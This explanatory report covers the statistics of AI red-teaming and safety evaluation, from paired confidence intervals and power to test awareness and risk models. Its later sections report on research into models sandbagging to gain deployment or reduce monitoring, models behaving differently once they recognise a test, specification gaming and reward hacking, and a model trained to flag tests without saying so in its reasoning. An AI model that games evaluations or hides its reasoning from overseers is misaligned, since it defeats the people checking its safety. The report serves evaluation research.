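People checking an any-of-K rate can stop reading a goal's flagged responses once they confirm one real success, because one is enough for the goal to count. If every flag for a goal is false, they have to read all of its flagged responses. This check removes false successes from the rate but doesn't recover real successes that the judge missed.

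### Whether the gap between A and B is luck

Now suppose that all the verdicts on A and B are right and return to one attempt per goal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's rate and the population's rate. When testers treat the two assistants' results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

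$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.15\times0.85}{200}+\frac{0.09\times0.91}{200}}\approx 3.2\text{ percentage points}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in about 95% of repeated studies. The interval for the 6-point difference runs from about −0.3 to 12.3 points. It includes zero, so on this analysis the assistants could be equally safe.

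But both assistants faced the same goals, and some goals are easier to achieve than others. Comparing the results goal by goal removes part of that variation. Suppose the 200 pairs of results look like this:

| | Attack succeeds on B | Attack fails on B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on A | 10 | 20 |
| Attack fails on A | 8 | 162 |

The 172 goals on which the assistants got the same result don't favour either one. The difference comes from the other 28, and its standard error is

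$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\left[\frac{20+8}{200}-\left(\frac{20-8}{200}\right)^2\right]}\approx 2.6\text{ percentage points}$$

The interval is now about 0.9 to 11.1 points, which excludes zero. The testers got it from the same data because they had kept the result for each goal, which a report with just two percentages would have left out.

Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance. It depends on the models agreeing to some extent on which questions are hard, as they usually do. If A and B had no successes in common, the paired interval would run from −0.7 to 12.7, slightly wider than the unpaired one.

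These calculations rely on the normal approximation, which works well for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, show that it usually produces intervals that are far too narrow for small tests. The company's 200 goals are near the limit of a few hundred, and the 50 goals in one category are well below it. If two of 50 attacks succeed, the normal approximation gives an interval from −1.4% to 9.4%, but a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, gives 1.1% to 13.5%. If none succeed, the normal approximation gives 0% to 0%, even though the true success rate is still uncertain.

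An exact test of the paired comparison assumes that neither assistant is safer, so each of the 28 disagreements is equally likely to go either way. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen about 3.6% of the time. This agrees with the paired interval, and both provide moderate evidence that B does better on requests of this kind.

An interval like this accounts only for chance variation in the goals the testers wrote and the responses they got. It doesn't account for a judge that mislabels one assistant's responses more often than the other's, which could shrink the gap to almost nothing.

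### Similar goals and repeated responses

Near-duplicate goals make these intervals too narrow. If the testers had written 40 requests in five wordings each, the variance would be larger by a factor of approximately

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of wordings per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. The paired interval would widen to about −2.9 to 14.9 points, and the evidence for B would be gone.

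Statisticians call such groups clusters and adjust the standard error for them. Miller tried this with Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The adjusted standard error was about three times the ordinary one, but on another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger, so testers can't guess the size of the effect from the number of clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. The paper avoids one source of this problem by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

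Repeated responses to the same goal also form a cluster. Suppose the testers collect ten responses from B to each of the 200 goals and find a success rate of 9%. Treating them as 2,000 independent results gives a margin of error of 1.3 points either way, but if a tenth of the goals have $p=0.9$ and the rest $p=0$, the real margin is 3.8 points. The testers can easily avoid this error by averaging the ten results for each goal and calculating the standard error from the 200 averages.

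Whether testers should write more goals or collect more responses depends on where the variation comes from. Miller divides the variance of an average over $n$ goals, with $K$ responses each, into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variance from the choice of questions data noise and the variance from random responses prediction noise. Collecting more responses per question reduces only the prediction noise. If every goal has $p=0.09$, there is no data noise, and a second response is as useful as a new goal. If a tenth of the goals have $p=0.9$ and the rest have $p=0$, prediction noise makes up only 11% of the variance with one response each, so even unlimited responses would barely narrow the interval. In Miller's example, where $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a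 second response to each question cuts the variance by a third, and further responses can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds.

Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise, because this can turn it into data noise, which repeating the questions can't reduce. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions.

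### How many goals a comparison needs

Testers can work out before a test whether it is large enough. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Miller derives the number of goals $n$ needed to detect a difference $\delta$. With one response per goal, it simplifies to

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the goal-by-goal differences. For the usual choices, a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the squared term is about 7.85. In the company's paired results, $V$ is about 0.136, so detecting a true 6-point difference would take roughly 300 goals. The company's 200 goals give it a power of about 63%. If the interval had included zero, the testers couldn't have concluded that A and B were equally safe, because a test this size would miss a 6-point difference more than a third of the time.

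Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many goals, or around 1,200 here. Sampling more responses per goal can help when the prediction noise is high. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten responses per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Comparing two systems on many hazards makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose A and B are equally safe and the testers compare them separately on cybercrime, fraud, violent crime and self-harm. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^4\approx19\%$. With 12 hazards it would be 46%. Similarly, an attacker's chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts.

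The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With four categories, each result would have to be 1.25% or lower to count as significant, so the 3.6% result above would no longer qualify. The company doesn't need to correct its overall comparison if it planned that comparison from the start, but it does if the testers looked at several comparisons and reported the most striking one. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing evaluation results, can apply these corrections along with paired and clustered analyses.

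Nguyen and colleagues report 81 success rates, each based on 50 goals, and sensibly present them as descriptive. Some of the smaller differences between these rates are bound to be noise.

### These 200 goals or all such requests

How wide the interval should be also depends on what the testers want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have included.

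Suppose again that a tenth of the company's goals have $p=0.9$ on B and the rest have $p=0$. If the testers only want to know how often B fails on these 200 goals, the choice of goals adds no uncertainty, and the margin around 9% is about 1.3 points. If they want to know about all requests of this kind, the margin is about 4 points, because another sample might contain more or fewer of the vulnerable goals. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of questions.

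Both answers are legitimate. A developer who wants to know whether a patch fixed 200 known failures needs the answer for that fixed set, while the company needs the answer for the wider population of its customers' requests. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$, is valid for the wider population but gives intervals that are too wide for the fixed set. Even the wider interval assumes that the goals are like a random sample from the population, and a few testers writing requests may not produce such a sample.

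Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which other fields use routinely but AI evaluators rarely do. A simple version for attack success would be

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_j+u_i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that an attempt at goal $i$ succeeds on system $j$, $\theta_j$ describes how vulnerable the system is, and $u_i$ describes how easy the goal is. The model assumes that the $u_i$ follow a distribution, usually normal. Fitting the model estimates all of these quantities together, so results from every system help to show which goals are easy.

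In tests with 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks, this approach gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to the usual averages, but with narrower intervals. The models averaged about 83% on both a set of reasoning problems about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies, but the approach showed that on the tables they were more consistent on each question and varied more from question to question. Testers who knew this would add more table questions and repeat the fallacy questions. They can also use the estimates of difficulty to find questions that may be faulty.

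The narrower intervals depend on the model's assumptions, and red-teaming data may not meet them. If most goals never succeed on any system, the data contain little information about how hard those goals are. A normal distribution also fits poorly if goals are either nearly certain to succeed or impossible. NIST notes that the models offer some ways to check their assumptions. For comparing two assistants with one attempt each, the paired interval is simpler and seems good enough.

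### Failures that never appeared in the test

Suppose the company fixes B, runs 200 independent attempts with new goals and finds no successes. The true rate needn't be zero. If it is $p$, the chance of no successes is $(1-p)^{200}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 1.5\%$$

So the upper 95% confidence bound is 1.5%, which can be approximated as $3/n$, here $3/200$. If B's true rate were 0.1%, the test would find no failures 82% of the time, yet 100,000 such requests from customers would produce about 100 failures.

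This calculation only works if the attempts are independent. If the 200 attempts were ten tries at each of 20 goals, and every goal either always or never succeeded, the test would contain only 20 independent pieces of evidence, and the upper bound would be about 14%. A judge that misses successes also raises the bound. With a true positive rate of 90%, zero flags in 200 attempts gives an upper bound of about 1.7%, and uncertainty about the 90% figure raises it further.

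A company that wants to show its failure rate is below 1% needs at least 299 independent attempts with no successes. For one in a million, it needs about three million. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets up such a test for an imperfect judge by comparing the failure rate measured by the judge with a threshold adjusted for the judge's errors. It assumes that the model's true failure rate is above the limit and certifies the model only if the evidence is strong enough to reject this. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a test that is too small will then fail to certify a safe model instead of approving a dangerous one.

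Nobody can run three million attempts for every hazard, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from small samples. They work with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it is harmful. The forecast works as follows:

1. The researchers draw a sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
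2. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small values.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the relationship between a score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ reaches, then $\log(1/n)=a\,Q(n)+b$.
4. They extend the line to a larger $n$, such as 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

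The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the highest values in large samples. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow a common type of distribution, one with a Gumbel tail, and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in actual use.

They tested the method on 100,000 model-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. This let them compare forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries with the actual results in samples of up to 90,000 and, for one of the measures, in simulated samples of up to 500,000. They also compared the method with a simpler log-normal forecast, which is fitted to all the scores instead of the highest ten. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

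| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Its forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors averaged below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast. This is probably the more useful comparison for safety decisions, since an underestimate gives false reassurance.

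Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which a developer can calculate without generating any responses. A smaller experiment, closer to a real test, sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword for the substance. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether its probability would exceed 0.5. But a keyword can appear in a useless response, so this experiment still didn't measure harmful help.

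The forecasts also lack confidence intervals, and because the line is fitted to only ten points, another sample of queries can give a different forecast. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas popular systems process billions of queries a day. They also considered only attackers who don't adapt to the target.

To use the method, the company would have to collect far more responses per goal than it has now. If a goal's elicitation probability is 0.1%, 100 responses will include no successes about 90% of the time, and the company can't fit the line to goals whose estimated probability is zero. It can reduce the number of responses needed by first sampling a few for every goal, then continuing only with the goals that might end up among the top ten.

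## Whether behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use

Anyone who uses test queries to forecast how a model will respond to real ones assumes that it will behave in use as it did in the test. This assumption can be false even when the judge is accurate and every repetition of the test gives the same result.

The test may not show everything the model can do. If the company tests whether B can break into a network but gives it only ten minutes and no tools, B will fail however often the testers repeat the test, but an attacker with a week and better software might get it to succeed. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. B might refuse a request that looks like a benchmark question but help a customer who asks for the same thing.

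### Tuning a test without overfitting it

Testers deal with the ten-minute problem through elicitation, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) treats as an experiment. They run the model on a few items, read the transcripts, change a prompt or setting, and run it again. They might reword an unclear instruction, change the answer format or allow more reasoning. They should record each change they try, including the settings they reject, along with the reason for it and its effect.

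To find the limit of a dangerous skill, testers should look for the prompt that suits each model, because they learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that works badly on it. Prompts and settings can therefore differ between models, but NAAIMES says the scoring criteria and graders should always stay the same.

Testers who repeatedly adjust their prompts on the same tasks can overfit to those tasks. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 20 tasks, and the model has an even chance of solving each task with any of the prompts. The scores will differ by luck, and the model will probably solve about 14 of the 20 tasks with the best-scoring prompt. On new tasks, it would solve about half with the same prompt.

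Testers can avoid this error by reporting the score on tasks that were not used for tuning. The NAAIMES split mentioned earlier is designed for this (a few items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation). The sets must not overlap, and nobody should look at the final set during tuning. Near-duplicates should stay in the same set, or the testers will in effect tune on the final tasks.

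These percentages are only a rule of thumb. NAAIMES notes that the number of items for exploration and tuning usually matters more than their share, so a very large test needn't use 70% of its items for tuning. In a small test, following the rule leaves too few items for a precise final result. If the company kept 50 of its 200 goals for the final evaluation, a 9% rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The advice in NAAIMES is also mainly for tests of capability, and it excludes both red teaming and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). The company sends its requests unchanged and has little to tune, so it could reasonably keep most of its goals for the final evaluation.

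The European Union's Code of Practice requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, matched to what potential misusers can do and to how people will use the model. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about such methods for models released in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some, including the use of "helpful-only" versions of a model, which don't refuse requests. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have used them without reporting it, but a reader who sees a low score for a dangerous skill can't tell how hard anyone tried to get a higher one.

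### How much reasoning to allow

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason before answering and can greatly change their scores. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra's score at low effort was less than a third of its score at maximum effort and about half of its score with no reasoning.

Effort can also affect how a model behaves. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often at higher effort, though the size of the effect varied substantially between models. A low-effort test could therefore understate both a dangerous skill and a tendency to misbehave.

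When a test measures a dangerous skill, the agent's token budget should match what an attacker could afford. Testers rarely know this figure, so they can run the test at several budgets and report all the results. If an agent solves 10% of the tasks with 100,000 tokens, 20% with a million and 30% with ten million, its score is still rising, and an attacker with more money would probably do better than 30%. If it instead solves 20% with a million and 21% with ten million, more tokens would probably add little.

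Testers can also divide the same total time into fewer long attempts or more short ones. The Future of Life Institute lists two arrangements for Google DeepMind's tests of machine-learning research, 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, which both come to about 32 hours. Longer runs suit tasks that need sustained work, while more runs help when success depends on a lucky start.

All of this assumes that the model does its best. A model could instead sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) says that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers the possibility that a model might do this on human instructions or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. To sandbag only in tests, a model has to recognise that it is being tested.

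### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

| Method | What testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test | Whether the model would have thought of this without the question |
| Reading the reasoning | Search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested | Recognition that the model doesn't write down |
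| Probing activations | Look for a pattern in the model's internal values that separates tests from real use | Whether the pattern reflects recognition or some other difference between the prompts |

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. An AUROC of 0.83 means that, given a random test transcript and a random real one, the model rates the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time.

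Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark with 746 transcripts, on which twelve models had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing questions for each, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. Every model rated the real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and mixing conversations from different models could change which model seemed most aware.

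Li and colleagues treat how often a model recognises a test when asked directly as an upper limit on how often it does so unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise it on its own. This is reasonable if the model answers honestly, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested that assumption.

Reading a model's reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it detects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 detected a test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. From the reasoning alone, the newer model would have seemed less aware of being tested.

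Models can start to reason about tests without being trained to recognise them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines such reasoning. Li and colleagues cite the post as evidence that this reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 during training aimed purely at improving capabilities. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

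Probing a model's internal values could in principle show that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in internal values between the two as a direction and measured how far other prompts lay along it. In all six open models, this measure separated real chats from the questions in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But it poorly predicted which prompts led the model to mention a test, and for most of the models it did no better than a random direction. The honesty questions also differ from real chats in topic and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences.

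To check such methods, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the sign § in its response whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They tried ten probes and two other families of methods for reading a model's internal values, and none identified the marked responses reliably. They consider this an easy case because the model relied on obvious cues.

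The sign is probably an imperfect label too. The model added it to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but to only 5.0% of its responses to HarmBench's harmful requests, a lower rate than the 14.8% in real chats. Models can still recognise red-teaming prompts as tests. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about StrongREJECT transcripts, it classified at least 90% of them as tests on every question.

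The newest system cards report more awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this score on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Other interpretability methods did poorly in Donnelly's experiment, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. cheema objects that the card gives almost no information about how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi concludes from Google's safety report on that model that awareness was much higher than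 before, with evidence both for and against an effect on the results.

### Whether noticing a test changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and some studies have found that recognition has little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models had at most a small effect on their answers. But they also cite experiments in which changing models' internal representations of being tested shifted their safety-related behaviour, in different directions for different models.

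Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six OpenAI models behaved worse in a test than in similar situations in real use. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they recognise a test. The study compared whether the models respected warnings they came across during a task. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

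The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate was only 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions.

This comparison alone doesn't prove that the guess caused the failure, since the confusing scenarios may also have been the hard ones. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation had no significant effect, but naming the right or the wrong objective moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective affect behaviour. The size of the gap between tests and real use is less certain, because the real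 situations only roughly matched the test.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without this line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, though they seem to contradict it, because the line hints that behaviour is what matters as well as announcing a test. peralice calls the work very tentative, and picked the line as the most telling change from an earlier experiment. The results are also relevant to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with more permissive safeguards, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

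The company could try something similar by resending its 200 goals to each assistant, adding a line saying that this is a test of whether the assistant refuses harmful requests. If the judge then flags 30 responses from A, as before, but only six from B instead of 18, B is sensitive to tests, and its original 9% may already be too low. If B's result stays at 18, B may behave the same in tests and in use, or it may have recognised the original test without being told.

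### More realistic scenarios

One remedy is to remove the signs that a model is being tested. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that more capable models are quicker to notice inconsistent tool results, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A company testing an email assistant could give its invented customers consistent histories and place the test message among ordinary ones.

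Testers have to keep making their scenarios more realistic, because a scenario that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. It's also hard to know whether a change has worked. If the model stops mentioning tests after the change, it may no longer recognise the test, or it may only have stopped writing about it. Testers should therefore also ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested, and check whether it says yes less often as well as mentioning tests less often.

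### Tests built from real conversations

Instead of inventing realistic requests, a developer can use real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. The developers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
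2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The developers fix the instructions for a grader model and use it to estimate how often each kind occurs.
5. After the release, the same grader scores real conversations with the new model, and the developers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. The method was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. It was right for 12 of the 13 disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were right for only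 7. Models showed about as much evaluation awareness in the simulated conversations as in real ones, and far less than in traditional tests.

The predicted rates were less accurate, though most were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real environment, such as tools that responded differently. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

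Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor also worked fairly well. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed, so there was little to predict. Prediction mattered more in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those.

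The same grader scored both the simulated and the real conversations, so a close match only shows that the method can predict what the grader will flag. If the grader misses half of the real misbehaviour both times, the two rates will agree but both will be too low. The sample also excluded business customers, conversations with attachments and traffic from developers' own applications, so the results may not apply to them.

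The company could try this with its own records by replaying conversations with A and having B write the next response. It would need about 100,000 turns to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a problem that occurs in 0.003% of turns, which is roughly the detection threshold that Williams and colleagues set. Random conversations also contain few determined attackers, so this method can't replace red teaming. Outsiders can use public collections of chats, which gave weaker but still informative predictions for OpenAI's models.

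### Checking tests against real use

Monitoring after release is the most direct check on a test, but it comes too late to influence the decision to release. A developer can get some of this information earlier by monitoring its own staff's use of the model, as OpenAI does. It can also use what it learns from monitoring to improve the next test. If B failed on 9% of the test goals but on 20% of comparable customer requests, the testers would have good reason to distrust a 5% result for B's successor.

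Comparable requests are hard to find. Customers who ask for help with fraud may word their requests differently from the testers, and some will try again after a refusal. The company should first select real requests that fit its threat model, ideally without looking at the responses, and have people label a random sample of them. If it looks only at conversations that its monitoring flagged, it will overlook failures that weren't flagged.

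### Ranking versions when the rates don't transfer

Arguably, a test needn't predict the real failure rate to be useful. A developer often only wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one, and Infobae reports that OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare models and catch regressions. If a test understates both versions' failure rates by the same proportion, it will still rank them correctly.

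This works if the two versions recognise the test about equally often and react in the same way. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that an assistant recognises as tests, $\alpha_{\mathrm{aware}}$ its failure rate on those attempts, and $\alpha_{\mathrm{use}}$ its failure rate otherwise. If recognition has nothing to do with how hard a request is to refuse, the test gives

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{test}}=(1-q)\,\alpha_{\mathrm{use}}+q\,\alpha_{\mathrm{aware}}$$

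Suppose both assistants refuse every request that they recognise as a test, and both would fail on 12% of the same requests in real use. If A recognises 20% of the test requests and B recognises 60%, their measured failure rates are 9.6% and 4.8%. B looks twice as safe, though customers would see no difference. Even if B failed on 18% of requests in real use, its measured rate would be 7.2%, still lower than A's.

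Newer models often recognise tests more easily, so developers can't assume that this error cancels out when they compare a new version with an old one. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts than Fable 5.1 both with and without the added line, but the gap was 23 points without the line and 46 with it. A developer's estimate of how much the new version had improved would therefore have depended heavily on whether the test included the line.

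A ranking can also be wrong because the test's requests are unrepresentative, even when nobody suspects that the model knows it is being tested. OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted the direction of change little better than a coin toss, although 13 cases are too few to measure their accuracy precisely. A new model may have learned to handle the prompts that earlier models failed on, while failing more often on others.

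## From test scores to a statement about risk

Even if the company knew exactly how often B gives harmful help to real customers, it wouldn't know how much harm B will do. An assistant that writes a usable scam message for 5% of the people who ask causes no losses if nobody asks, or if everyone who asks could have found the same text online. An assistant that fails on 0.1% of requests could do great damage if millions of people ask and each failure is serious.

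Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and a success rate is only one part of the likelihood. The European AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) accordingly lists model evaluation, risk modelling and risk estimation as separate parts of a risk analysis.

### A risk model for fraud

A simple model of the harm from fraud multiplies five inputs:

$$H=N\times\alpha\times g\times u\times L$$

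$H$ is the extra loss that B causes in a year, $N$ is the number of requests for help with fraud, and $\alpha$ is the share that succeed. Later safeguards, such as account monitoring, stop some of the users who succeed, and $g$ is the share of successes that get past these safeguards. Of those, $u$ is the share that lead to a completed fraud that would not otherwise have happened, and $L$ is the average loss per fraud.

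The company's test supplies $\alpha$. The other figures below are invented for this example.

| Input | Central value | Range | Annual loss if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, $N$ | 20,000 | 5,000 to 80,000 | $2,350 to $37,600 |
| Success rate, $\alpha$ | 4.7% | 0% to 11.5% | $0 to $23,000 |
| Share past later safeguards, $g$ | 40% | 20% to 80% | $4,700 to $18,800 |
| Share causing an extra fraud, $u$ | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | $940 to $94,000 |
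| Loss per fraud, $L$ | $2,500 | $625 to $10,000 | $2,350 to $37,600 |

With the central values, 940 requests succeed, 376 get past the later safeguards and about four lead to an extra fraud, for a loss of $9,400 a year.

The central value of $\alpha$ is B's 9% after the correction for judge errors. Its range is a 95% confidence interval that allows for the limited number of goals and the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, assuming those rates were measured on 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures. Each source contributes about half of the variance. The model also assumes that B's overall rate applies to fraud and that each request is a single attempt. To account for people who keep trying, the company would have to count people instead of requests and use an any-of-K rate.

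Several inputs could be wrong at once, so analysts often use a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats thousands of times. Suppose the four invented ranges are 95% ranges of log-normal distributions (which suit quantities that could be wrong by some factor), $\alpha$ follows a normal distribution cut off at zero, and the inputs are independent. Then 95% of the results would lie between about $230 and $240,000, with a median of about $9,000. The average would be about $37,000, because a few very large losses raise it.

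The top of this range is about 1,000 times the bottom. If the company knew B's success rate exactly, the ratio would still be about 500. If it knew $u$ exactly instead, the ratio would fall to about 200. The most important input is therefore how often B's help leads to a fraud that wouldn't have happened without it, which red teaming doesn't measure. The company would learn more from a study comparing what people can do with and without the assistant.

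Comparing A with B is easier, because inputs that are the same for both cancel out. If only the success rate differs, A's rate of 11.8% makes it about 2.5 times as risky as B, whatever the number of requests or the loss per fraud. But a newer assistant may also give better help. If B's help were three times as likely as A's to lead to an extra fraud, B would be riskier even though it refuses more requests.

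### Severity weights and heatmaps

Many assessments skip these steps and combine the test scores directly. For an agent tested on several domains of risk, the usual formula is

$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. If a company gives violent crime five times the weight of fraud, it is treating one success on violent crime as being as bad as five on fraud. People can disagree with that judgement, but they can at least see it.

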